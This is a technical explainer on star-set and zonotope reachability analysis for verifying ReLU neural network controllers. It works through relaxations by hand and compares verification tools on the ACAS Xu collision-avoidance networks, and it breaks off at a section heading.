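# Star-set and zonotope reachability for ReLU neural network controllers

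## The control loop and the sets that enclose its states

Reachability analysis can prove that a machine under automatic control stays within safe limits. Given a region of possible starting states, an algorithm computes a set that contains every state the machine can enter over some period. If that set contains no dangerous states, the machine cannot reach one during that period. Simulation, which is more common in industry, tests one run at a time and can never cover every possible run. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, trace the method to the checking of digital systems in the 1980s and date its spread to continuous physical systems to the 1990s.

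When the controller is a neural network, the algorithm has to propagate sets through the network as well as through the physics. Algorithms for networks of ReLU neurons, the simplest common type, often use star sets and zonotopes, two ways of describing regions of many-dimensional space.

### Sample, compute, hold

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers such as positions and velocities, and differential or difference equations describe how x changes. A digital controller acts on the plant at fixed intervals of length T, the control period. At time kT a sensor samples the state x_k. The network N computes a command u_k = N(x_k). An actuator then holds u_k constant for one control period while the plant evolves according to

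ẋ = f(x, u_k, w),

where w is a disturbance of limited size. At time (k+1)T the cycle begins again.

The hold matters for safety because the controller cannot correct the plant between samples. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's friendly competition among tools for such loops. The competition's cruise controller has a control period of 0.1 seconds, and one of its controllers for a cart with a rotating arm has a period of one second. One entrant, immrax, feeds the state to the network continuously instead of modelling the hold, so its results apply to a slightly different system.

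A ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector y, forms z = Wy + b with a fixed weight matrix W and bias vector b, and replaces every entry z_j by max(0, z_j). The output layer usually leaves out the maximum. Suppose one fixes, for every neuron, whether its input is positive or negative. At each neuron the maximum is then either the identity or zero, so a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros can stand in for it. A network with two hidden layers becomes

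W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

which is an affine function of x, that is, a linear map plus a constant. The inputs that produce this pattern of signs are the ones that satisfy one linear inequality per neuron. Within a bounded input region they form a polytope, a bounded set that finitely many linear inequalities cut out.

A ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes and computes an affine function on each. The one-neuron controller u = −max(0, p + v), for a vehicle with position p and velocity v, has two such regions. It does nothing where p + v ≤ 0 and brakes in proportion to p + v elsewhere. A network with N neurons has at most 2^N regions, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. Most of these patterns never occur in practice, but the bound explains much of the difficulty described below.

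### Reachable sets and three verdicts

Let X₀ be the set of allowed starting states. The reachable sets over K steps follow by recursion from R₀ = X₀. The set R_{k+1} contains every state the plant can be in at time (k+1)T if it was in R_k at time kT, received the command for that state, and was subject to any allowed disturbance. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) states that the trajectories avoid the unsafe regions if and only if the exact reachable sets do. To check safety between samples, the analysis also needs a flowpipe, a sequence of sets that covers all trajectories over whole time intervals.

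Exact sets are rarely practical to compute. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying a network is NP-complete even without a plant. The exact image of one convex set through a ReLU network with v neurons can consist of 2^v convex sets (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022, *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*), and in a closed loop each of these sets is an input to the next step. There may be no exact algorithm for the plant. Althoff and colleagues point out that reachability is undecidable even for some systems that switch between constant velocities, though a finite time horizon makes some such problems decidable.

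Most tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and possibly more. For the network, this typically means enclosing the graph of max(0, x) in a triangle or a parallelogram. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the system is safe, but if it contains some, the system may still be safe. Suppose a car must stop before the 10-metre mark and can get no further than 9.8 metres. An enclosure that ends at 9.9 metres proves that the car is safe. One that ends at 10.3 metres is inconclusive, because a car that overruns the mark could have the same enclosure.

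There are therefore three possible verdicts. A requirement is *verified* if the enclosure does not intersect the unsafe set, *falsified* if an actual trajectory is found that violates the requirement, and *unknown* otherwise. An algorithm is sound if the requirement holds whenever the algorithm reports "verified", and complete if it always determines whether the requirement holds. Exact analysis is sound and complete, while over-approximation is only sound.

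The exact solver in the tool NNV (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) returns safe or unsafe, with a set of counterexamples if unsafe. The over-approximate solver returns safe or uncertain. If the result is uncertain, NNV runs simulations to look for a violation, and the verdict is unsafe if it finds one and unknown otherwise. In the paper's cruise-control study, it ran these simulations from 1,000 random starting points.

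Even a simulation that violates the requirement is slightly uncertain evidence, because numerical simulators make rounding and integration errors. CORA, another tool, starts with random runs, and when one violates the requirement, it repeats that run with sets to confirm that the violation is real.

### Four ways to describe a set

If a vehicle's position p and velocity v are each known only to lie between −1 and 1, its possible states (p, v) fill a square. Coasting for one unit of time changes each state to (p + v, v), so the possible states then fill a parallelogram with corners (−2, −1), (0, −1), (2, 1) and (0, 1).

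A box gives a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate:

{x : l ≤ x ≤ u}.

A box's sides have to be parallel to the axes. The smallest box around the parallelogram is [−2, 2] × [−1, 1], which has an area of 8, while the parallelogram has an area of 4. Half of the box therefore consists of states the vehicle cannot reach, such as a position of 2 with a velocity of −1.

A polytope in inequality form is

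{x : Ax ≤ b},

with one row of A for each face. The parallelogram needs four rows: −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. (A list of corners describes the same set, but a box in n dimensions already has 2^n corners.)

A zonotope is a centre c plus a weighted sum of vectors called generators, where each weight ranges freely over [−1, 1]:

{c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q : −1 ≤ β_i ≤ 1}.

The parallelogram has centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (1, 1).

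A star set has the same form, with basis vectors v_i in place of generators, but its weights obey a system of linear inequalities, the predicate:

{c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Cα ≤ d}.

Every zonotope is a star whose predicate is −1 ≤ α_i ≤ 1. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* that, with further inequalities, stars can describe any bounded polytope. For example, restricting the parallelogram to positions x₁ ≥ 0 gives a triangle with corners (0, −1), (2, 1) and (0, 1). In the drawing, o marks the origin.

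```
enclosing box        zonotope/polytope      star/polytope, x1 >= 0

+---------------+            +-------+      +-------+
|               |          /       /        |     /
|       o       |        /   o   /          o   /
|               |      /       /            | /
+---------------+    +-------+              +
```

### What the operations cost

A verifier for the control loop repeats a few set operations many thousands of times. It applies affine maps for the network's layers and for linear plants, and it adds one set to another to account for disturbances. When a ReLU neuron's input can take both signs, the verifier intersects the set with a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. It also finds the range of each neuron's input and tests whether sets are empty.

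| Operation | Box | Polytope (inequalities) | Zonotope | Star, linear predicate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affine map | result is generally not a box | cheap only for invertible maps | multiply centre and generators | multiply centre and basis |
| Sum of two sets | add the limits | exponential in the dimension | join the generator lists | join bases and predicates |
| Cut with a half-space | result is generally not a box | add a row | result is generally not a zonotope | add a row to the predicate |
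| Range of a coordinate | read off | linear program | closed formula | linear program |
| Emptiness | compare the limits | linear program | never empty | linear program |

The affine map is where polytopes in inequality form lose. If the matrix has no inverse, the cost is exponential in the dimension, as *M-Representation of Polytopes* (2023) records, and ReLU networks are full of such matrices: setting one coordinate to zero is a map without an inverse. NNV's polytope method also has to convert back and forth between inequalities and corners. For a star, the calculation is one line:

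W(c + Σα_i v_i) + b = (Wc + b) + Σα_i (Wv_i).

An affine map changes a star set's centre and basis vectors but leaves the predicate on the weights α unchanged. Zonotopes have the same property, with each weight always ranging over [−1, 1]. Boxes lack it, and Kochdumper and Althoff (2020) remark in *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes* that algorithms based on boxes often split them into smaller ones to regain accuracy.

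For a cut, take the half-space of all x with h·x ≤ g and substitute the formula for the star. The condition becomes

α₁(h·v₁) + … + α_m(h·v_m) ≤ g − h·c,

which is one more linear inequality on the weights. The centre and the basis stay as they are. In the example, x₁ ≥ 0 turns into −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0, a fifth row under the four that say −1 ≤ α_i ≤ 1.

A zonotope's representation cannot store this row, and the cut set is usually not a zonotope. Reversing the sign of every weight sends each point of a zonotope to its mirror image through the centre, so all zonotopes are point-symmetric, as *Out of the Shadows* (2025) notes, and a triangle is not. Some cuts do leave a zonotope; for example, cutting a square parallel to a side leaves a rectangle. An algorithm that uses only zonotopes must cover the triangle with something larger. Zonotopes are also convex (free of dents and holes), and any convex,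 point-symmetric set that contains a triangle has at least twice its area. Here that is the area of the parallelogram before the cut, so the new zonotope cannot have a smaller area than the original. *Certified Set Convergence for Piecewise Affine Systems* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations on the weights and can describe any bounded polytope, as stars with linear predicates can.

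In their comparison of set types, Althoff and colleagues put a dash for the intersection of star sets, meaning that no closed formula exists. This is correct for their definition, which allows any predicate. For linear predicates, the only ones that matter from here on, the row above gives the formula.

Ranges are harder to compute for stars than for zonotopes. Coordinate j of a zonotope runs over c_j plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its generators' j-th entries, so the position in the parallelogram lies in 0 ± (1 + 1), or [−2, 2]. No such formula gives the triangle's range of [0, 2]. The algorithm has to solve two linear programs, one to minimise and one to maximise a linear function under the predicate's inequalities. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a tool that uses constrained zonotopes, reports that solvers have difficulty scaling as networks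 grow and constraints accumulate. NNV reduces the number of linear programs by first estimating each range from the limits of the individual weights, in effect treating the star as a zonotope. If that rough range lies on one side of zero, the neuron's behaviour is settled and no linear program is needed.

The sum of two sets contains every x + y with x from one and y from the other, chosen independently. This is right for a disturbance. For example, a velocity error of up to 0.5 gives the parallelogram a third generator, (0, 0.5), and makes it a hexagon. But a command depends on the state, so summing their sets can include values that never occur. If x lies in [−1, 1] and the controller sets u = −x, then x + u is always 0, yet the sum of the two ranges is [−2, 2]. This added error is called dependency loss. Tran and colleagues explain that stars can avoid it with linear plants because the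 state and command can share the same weights α, which makes adding them an affine map rather than a sum of independent sets.

### Where star sets came from

Star sets were used to verify linear systems before they were applied to neural networks. In *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*, Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016) aimed to verify linear plants with as few simulations as possible. Some earlier methods followed every corner of the starting polytope, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the dimension. But in a linear system, the difference between two trajectories depends linearly on the difference between their starting points. An n-dimensional system therefore needs only n + 1 simulations, one from the star's centre c and one from c + v_i for each basis vector v_i. The end point of the simulation from c is the new centre, and subtracting it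 from the other end points gives the new basis vectors.

Their example is a car with a constant acceleration of 2, whose position and velocity both start within 1 of 3. Three simulations are enough. After 2 units of time, the centre is at position 13 and velocity 7. The basis vector for position is still (1, 0), but the one for velocity is now (2, 1), because a car that starts one unit faster ends up two units farther along. The predicate does not change. If the starting set were a disc instead of a square, the same three simulations would work with a different predicate.

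The original definition allowed at most n basis vectors. Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, dropped this limit so that they could add stars together, as plants with outside inputs require. They let the input take any value in a bounded set but held it constant over each time step, much as a digital controller does. Each step adds weights and inequalities to the star, but they still analysed a system with 10,914 dimensions, about two orders of magnitude more than existing tools could handle, and found previously unknown violations in benchmark models. When a star meets the unsafe set, the linear program gives specific values of the weights, which determine a starting state and a sequence of inputs that lead to the violation. The guarantee covers only the instants at the ends of the steps, and it is only as accurate as the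 n + 1 simulations it relies on.

Tran and colleagues then applied star sets to ReLU networks, whose layers require affine maps and intersections with half-spaces, both of which are easy to compute on stars. In the worst case their exact algorithm produces 2^N stars for N neurons, though they report that the actual number is usually much smaller.

Five tools recur in work on these methods:

- NNV is a MATLAB toolbox from VeriVITAL, a research group at Vanderbilt University, built around star sets and linked to CORA for the analysis of plants.
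- CORA is a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that verifies networks alone or in a control loop, mainly with polynomial zonotopes, a curved relative of the zonotope.
- JuliaReach, in the Julia language, sends zonotopes through the network and encloses the plant's motion in polynomials with error intervals.
- nnenum is Stanley Bak's Python tool for ReLU networks on their own, which enumerates their affine pieces with star sets and uses zonotopes to save work.
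- StarV, a Python tool from Hoang-Dung Tran's group, adds probabilities to star sets, so that it can bound how likely a violation is.

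## How one ReLU layer changes a set, worked by hand

The affine part of a layer moves a star set or a zonotope without error. The difficulty comes from max(0, z), and two neurons are enough to show it. Let the input x = (x₁, x₂) range over the square [−1, 1]², and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂,  y₁ = max(0, z₁),  y₂ = max(0, z₂),  y = y₁ + y₂.

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two neurons on the same square to introduce the verifier DeepPoly.

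As a star, the square has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the predicate −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. The weights α₁ and α₂ are the inputs x₁ and x₂. The layer's matrix turns the basis vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the possible pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Both z₁ and z₂ range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable, meaning their inputs can be negative or positive.

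### The exact answer: four stars

The exact algorithm of Tran and colleagues deals with one neuron at a time. It first cuts the diamond along z₁ = 0. Where z₁ ≥ 0 the neuron changes nothing, so that half keeps its centre and basis and gains the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0. Where z₁ ≤ 0 the neuron outputs zero. That half gains the opposite inequality, and the algorithm sets the first entry of its centre and of each basis vector to zero, which leaves the basis (0, 1) and (0, −1). (Both halves can include the line z₁ = 0, because both rules give zero there.) Cutting each half along z₂ = 0 in the same way produces four stars:

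| Signs | Added to the predicate | (y₁, y₂) | y | Range of y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | (α₁ + α₂, α₁ − α₂) | 2α₁ | [0, 2] |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (α₁ + α₂, 0) | α₁ + α₂ | [0, 2] |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | (0, α₁ − α₂) | α₁ − α₂ | [0, 2] |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

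The true range of y is therefore [0, 2]. In the (y₁, y₂) plane, the star with both neurons active is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The other three stars are two of its sides and one of its corners, so they add no new outputs.

The four stars are still worth keeping because their weights link each output to the inputs that produce it. Suppose y must stay below 1.5. Adding y ≥ 1.5 to the four predicates empties the last star and gives the others the constraints 2α₁ ≥ 1.5, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1.5 and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 1.5. The weights that remain are exactly the inputs that violate the requirement. Tran and colleagues call this the complete counter input set, and a simulation would find only individual points in it.

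### Intervals

Interval arithmetic needs the least work. Each z lies in [−2, 2], each neuron's output lies in [0, 2], and the sum lies in [0, 4]. But y₁ reaches 2 only at x = (1, 1), and y₂ reaches 2 only at x = (1, −1), so the sum could reach 4 only if x₂ were both 1 and −1. This overestimate is called dependency loss, and it occurs because interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, without accounting for their shared inputs.

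### One star and a triangle

An over-approximation can keep the shared inputs and still avoid splitting. If an unstable neuron's input lies between l and u, the graph of max(0, z) runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and on to (u, u). The smallest convex set around it is the triangle with those three corners:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The star relaxation adds one weight to stand for the neuron's output and puts these three inequalities into the predicate. In the example l = −2 and u = 2, and the new weights are α₃ for y₁ and α₄ for y₂:

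α₃ ≥ 0,  α₃ ≥ α₁ + α₂,  α₃ ≤ (α₁ + α₂)/2 + 1,

α₄ ≥ 0,  α₄ ≥ α₁ − α₂,  α₄ ≤ (α₁ − α₂)/2 + 1.

The resulting star has basis vectors (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two original vectors are now zero, but α₁ and α₂ still constrain α₃ and α₄ through the predicate. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ α₁ + 2 ≤ 3, so the range is [0, 3].

The pseudocode of Tran and colleagues has a misprint in the third inequality. The constant should be u(c − l)/(u − l), where c is the centre's entry for the neuron. With the printed constant, the star in this example would be empty, so every requirement would appear to hold.

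The error comes from the space between the triangle's top side and the graph. At x = (1, 0) both neurons receive 1 and output 1, but the triangles allow 1.5 each. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family*, call the triangle the least conservative relaxation that convex, linear constraints permit. That is true of one neuron at a time. Taken together, the two neurons also satisfy

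y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

Checking the square's four corners proves the inequality, because its left side is convex in x and its right side is linear. The two triangles do not imply this inequality, and adding it would tighten the range to the exact [0, 2]. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) illustrates the same gap between relaxing neurons one at a time and in pairs. The drawback of using pairs is that a wide layer has many of them.

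### A zonotope and a parallelogram

A zonotope cannot represent the triangle, because zonotopes are point-symmetric and the triangle is not. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, which came shortly before DeepPoly, Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented a zonotope verifier called DeepZ and worked out which parallelogram to use instead. Its left and right sides are vertical, at z = l and z = u, and its other two sides share a slope λ between 0 and 1.

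The lower side can be y = λz, which is never above max(0, z). The upper side must lie on or above both (l, 0) and (u, u). When λ is small, (u, u) determines the vertical gap between the sides, which is u(1 − λ) and shrinks as λ grows. When λ is large, (l, 0) determines the gap, which is −λl and grows with λ. The gap is smallest when the two expressions are equal, at λ = u/(u − l). The upper side then passes through both points and coincides with the top of the triangle.

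Half the gap is μ = −λl/2. The middle line of the parallelogram is λz + μ, and a new generator with weight ε in [−1, 1] covers the distance up and down from it:

y = λz + μ + με.

*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the same shape as the triangle with its lower boundary replaced by a line parallel to the top. The shape's area is −lu, twice the triangle's, so no zonotope containing the triangle has a smaller area.

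In the example λ and μ are both 1/2, and

y = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2 = 1 + x₁ + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2.

The input x₂ cancels. Since x₁, ε₃ and ε₄ each range over [−1, 1], y lies in 1 ± (1 + 1/2 + 1/2), or [−1, 3]. The upper limit matches the star's because the parallelogram and the triangle share the same upper edge. The lower limit is too low, since the sum of two ReLU outputs cannot be negative. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that the parallelogram is smaller than the interval method's box but not strictly better, because it contains negative outputs and the box does not.

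The width of the new generator affects how tight the output bound is. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through the same network on the smaller square [0, 1]². There z₁ is never negative, so only the second neuron needs a relaxation. The true range is again [0, 2], and the formula above gives [0, 2.5]. The paper gets [0, 3], which is sound but no tighter than the interval bound, because it uses an error term of 0.5 where 0.25 would be enough.

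### The ranking depends on the question

DeepPoly keeps the upper side of the triangle but only one of the two lower sides, y ≥ 0 or y ≥ z, whichever leaves the smaller area. To bound a later quantity, it substitutes these inequalities backwards until only the inputs remain. Here it uses y ≥ 0 for both neurons and finds the range [0, 3], the same range as the star set gives.

Keeping both lower sides would give four lower limits on y, namely 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁, one for each row of the table above. A sum of p such outputs would have 2^p lower limits, so Singh and colleagues drop one side. A star can keep both because it stores two inequalities per neuron without listing their combinations, and a linear program then computes the bounds on y.

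In a control loop, the range of y is only part of what matters, because the plant combines the command y with the state. Suppose the next step depends on y − x₁. Its exact value is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it ranges over [0, 1]. In the zonotope, x₁ cancels, leaving 1 + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2, which ranges over [0, 2]. DeepPoly's only lower bound on y is y ≥ 0, so its lower limit for y − x₁ is −1.

| Method | Enclosure of one neuron | Its area here | Range of y | Range of y − x₁ |
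| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | the graph itself | 0 | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
| Star relaxation | triangle | 2 | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| DeepPoly | triangle with one lower side | 4 | [0, 3] | [−1, 2] |
| Zonotope | parallelogram | 4 | [−1, 3] | [0, 2] |
| Intervals | box | 8 | [0, 4] | [−1, 5] |

DeepPoly gives a tighter bound than the zonotope on y and a looser one on y − x₁. Given the same l and u, the star relaxation is never looser than either, because its triangle lies inside all the other enclosures.

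### A whole layer, and what it costs

For a layer of any width, the algorithm applies the weights and biases to each incoming set and then computes lower and upper bounds, l and u, on every neuron's input. If l ≥ 0, it leaves that coordinate unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it sets the coordinate to zero. Only unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, need a split, a triangle or a parallelogram. The output sets become the input sets of the next layer, and the exact algorithm can process them in parallel because no star depends on another.

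| Method | Sets after N unstable neurons | Added per unstable neuron | How it finds l and u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | up to 2^N stars | one inequality in each half | linear programs |
| Star relaxation | one star | one weight, three inequalities | linear programs |
| Zonotope | one zonotope | one generator | sums of absolute values |

For a network with five inputs, each confined to an interval, and 300 hidden neurons, the star relaxation produces one star with at most 305 weights and 910 inequalities. The exact method could produce 2^300 stars, each with only five weights and at most 310 inequalities, and a safety check would have to test every one against the unsafe set.

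Geometry usually keeps the number of stars far below 2^N. With two inputs, each of the N neurons in the first layer cuts the input plane along a straight line, and N lines divide a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 pieces. For 50 neurons that is 1,276, while 2^50 is about 10^15. Later layers cut the pieces again, and more inputs allow more pieces, but Tran and colleagues counted only 421 stars for one aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 hidden neurons.

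A verifier can also relax first and split only where the result is inconclusive. This is branch and bound, which *Learning to Split* (2025) describes as a tree whose branches each fix the sign of one neuron. Suppose the requirement in the example is y ≤ 2.5. The star relaxation gives a maximum of 3, which is above the limit, so the result is inconclusive. After a split on z₁, the half with z₁ ≤ 0 has a maximum of 2 even with the second neuron relaxed, so it needs no further splitting. The other half still has a maximum of 3, but splitting it on z₂ lowers the maximum to 2 in both parts. The proof needs three stars instead of four. In a large network, proving the requirement for one branch early can avoid checking an enormous number of sign patterns separately.

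### Why stars need linear programs

The closed formula for a zonotope's range works because each weight can be chosen independently of the others. A coordinate is largest when each weight is 1 or −1, matching the sign of its coefficient.

The weights of a star constrain one another. In the relaxed star, y is α₃ + α₄. Each of these weights can reach 2, but not at the same point, because α₃ = 2 requires x = (1, 1), where α₄ is at most 1. Adding their separate maxima would give 4, the interval answer. Finding the true maximum of 3 requires solving a linear program over all the weights and inequalities together. These programs get larger from layer to layer, and Tran and colleagues name them as the main reason zonotopes are so much faster than stars.

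Skipping the linear programs can give looser bounds l and u, which make the triangle larger. At z = 0, the triangle's top side is at height −ul/(u − l), which is 1 with the correct bounds of ±2 but would be 1.5 with bounds of ±3. The next layer then receives a larger set, which leads to wider bounds and larger triangles there.

NNV lets the user choose how much of this error to accept. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) lists exact and approximate star methods, a DeepPoly-style abstract-domain method, and a family of relaxed methods. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) explains that a parameter in the relaxed methods sets how many of the linear programs NNV replaces with faster estimates. Setting it to zero replaces none and gives the ordinary star relaxation. NNV has also long had a zonotope mode, which Tran and colleagues recommend mainly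 for very small input sets. A small input set leaves few neurons unstable, so few parallelograms add error.

### Other activation functions

The same procedure works for any activation function made of straight pieces. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small factor γ instead of replacing them with zero. Antal and colleagues split the set in two as before and scale the negative part by γ. The relaxation is again a triangle, with y ≥ γz in place of y ≥ 0 and a top side from (l, γl) to (u, u).

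Hard tanh returns its input unchanged between a lower and an upper limit and is constant outside them. It has three pieces, so an exact split can produce three stars per neuron, and the worst case rises from 2^N stars to 3^N. If a neuron's input range crosses only one of the two bends, a triangle with three inequalities encloses the graph. If it crosses both, the enclosure has four sides. Hard sigmoid works the same way, except that its middle piece also rescales the input. Antal and colleagues also cover the unit step, which jumps from one constant to another.

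Smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh are not made of finitely many straight pieces, so splitting cannot make the analysis exact. DeepZ encloses them in parallelograms whose slope is the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u. CORA can replace the parallelogram's straight middle line with a quadratic curve, for ReLU as well as for smooth functions. The resulting sets are curved, so neither a zonotope nor a star with linear inequalities can represent them.

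## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: exact analysis by splitting

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, the system advises its own aircraft which way to turn. The advice originally came from a very large lookup table. To save memory, the developers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table. Researchers have since tested almost every verifier for ReLU networks on them.

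Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five outputs. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) lists the inputs as the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The networks are named N₁₁ to N₅₉, where the first digit stands for the previous advisory and the second for the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

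The experiments below examine single evaluations of isolated networks and do not model the aircraft's motion. Most of them test φ3, which requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The inputs it covers form a five-dimensional box. An output violates φ3 if the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four scores. This condition is four linear inequalities, so one linear program per output star can check whether the star contains a violation.

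### Ninety cores against one

Tran and colleagues presented their exact star algorithm in 2019 with 17 tests on these networks, 11 of them for φ3. They compared it with an earlier exact method that stores polytopes as inequalities, and with Reluplex, a 2017 solver that treats every ReLU as a choice between two linear cases and searches through the choices without computing a reachable set.

The star algorithm proved that the requirement held in all 17 tests. It was on average 18.9 times faster than Reluplex and more than 70 times faster than the polytope method, which reached its one-hour limit in seven tests. But Reluplex does not run in parallel, whereas both set-based methods used 90 cores of a rented Amazon server with 96 cores and 384 GB of memory.

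In the paper's analysis of φ3 on N₂₈, the 2019 star algorithm was slightly slower than Reluplex when run on one core, taking 790 seconds against 653. It was faster with more cores because its work is easy to divide, taking 80 seconds on ten cores and 31 seconds on 90. Going from one core to ten made the analysis almost ten times faster, but going from ten to 90 made it only another 2.6 times faster.

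Building the output set takes about 95% of the running time. The set can then be reused to check other properties over the same inputs, whereas Reluplex has to start again for each property.

The over-approximate methods ran on a single core. The star relaxation proved 14 of the 17 cases, typically in about six seconds each. The DeepPoly-style method proved six in similar times. The zonotope method took about a tenth of a second or less but proved only five.

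### From 60 output stars back to the inputs

φ3 holds on N₂₈, so there were no violations to trace. To demonstrate the tracing, Tran and colleagues invented a requirement that fails: the score for "clear of conflict" must not be 15.8 or more while the score for "strong right" is 15.09 or less. The output set of N₂₈ consists of 421 stars, and 60 of them contain such outputs.

Each output star i has its own centre cᵢ, basis Vᵢ and predicate Pᵢ, but all 421 use the same weights α as the input box. The layers changed only the centres and bases, and the splits only added inequalities. On the inputs that satisfy Pᵢ, the network is affine, and the input c + Vα produces the output cᵢ + Vᵢα. The algorithm can therefore translate the violation into two inequalities on α. Writing "coc" and "sr" for the rows that belong to the two scores, they are

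Vᵢ[coc]·α ≥ 15.8 − cᵢ[coc],

Vᵢ[sr]·α ≤ 15.09 − cᵢ[sr].

The algorithm adds them to Pᵢ and solves a linear program to see whether any α remains. For 361 stars none does. For each of the other 60, it keeps the extended predicate P̄ᵢ and puts back the centre and basis of the input box:

{c + Vα : P̄ᵢ(α) holds}.

Together, these 60 sets contain exactly the inputs that violate the requirement. Building them took just under one second because the output set, which takes the most time to compute, was already available. Tran and colleagues suggest drawing training examples from the complete set to make the network more robust.

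Complete sets can be far larger than this one. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues computed one for φ2, a requirement about distant and much slower intruders. On N₁₆, the output set had 376,352 stars, of which 80,621 contained violations, and the analysis took 1,287 seconds on 16 cores. NNV's exhaustive search took 13,740 seconds. The tool nnenum took only 1.6 seconds because it stops at the first counterexample.

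The violating region is tiny, although it consists of 80,621 pieces. StarV gives it a probability of about 9 in a million under an assumed distribution of inputs. The same table reports a sampling estimate of 0.4 in a million, because four of ten million random inputs fell in the region. At StarV's probability, about 90 should have, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

### All 45 networks on a desktop computer

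In 2020 Tran and colleagues tested φ3 on all 45 networks with NNV, this time on four cores of a desktop computer. The comparison also included two more exact tools: Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and ReluVal, which propagates intervals with symbolic bounds and splits the input box.

| Method | φ3 holds | φ3 violated | Unknown | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reluplex | 42 | 3 | 0 | 28,454 s |
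| Marabou | 42 | 3 | 0 | 19,466 s |
| NNV, exact stars | 42 | 3 | 0 | 1,371 s |
| ReluVal | 42 | 3 | 0 | 416 s |
| NNV, DeepPoly-style | 19 | 0 | 26 | 72 s |
| NNV, star relaxation | 29 | 0 | 16 | 52 s |
| NNV, zonotopes | 2 | 0 | 43 | 3 s |

The original table labels its columns SAT and UNSAT, and the paper's text explains SAT as safe and UNSAT as unsafe. This is the wrong way round. A solver looks for an input that violates the requirement, so "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists and the requirement holds. The paper's own numbers fit only this reading. Its text credits the star relaxation with proving 29 networks safe, and the 29 is in the UNSAT column. The over-approximate methods, which cannot prove a violation, all have zeros under SAT. (The table also prints 10 instead of 19 for the DeepPoly-style method. The text and the list of individual networks both give 19.)

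The three violations are on N₁₇, N₁₈ and N₁₉. On N₁₇, Tran and colleagues found violations in all 500 output stars, with a total probability equal to that of the whole input box. Consistent with this, *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* reports that its search identified violating networks for φ3 in the first affine region it visited. The violations may not be defects, because the three networks are for aircraft that will keep their vertical separation for a minute or more and whose last advisory was "clear of conflict", so repeating that advisory could be reasonable.

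Exact stars were about 21 times faster than Reluplex in this comparison, using four cores instead of 90. ReluVal, another exact method, took less than a third as long as exact stars on φ3, and 27 seconds compared with their 470 on a similar requirement, φ4.

In the list of individual networks, the DeepPoly-style method proved φ3 on N₁₁, N₁₂ and N₁₃, but the star relaxation did not. With exact ranges, the star relaxation is never looser than the DeepPoly-style one, so either the list or one of the two implementations probably contains an error.

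### Why there are thousands of stars and not 2³⁰⁰

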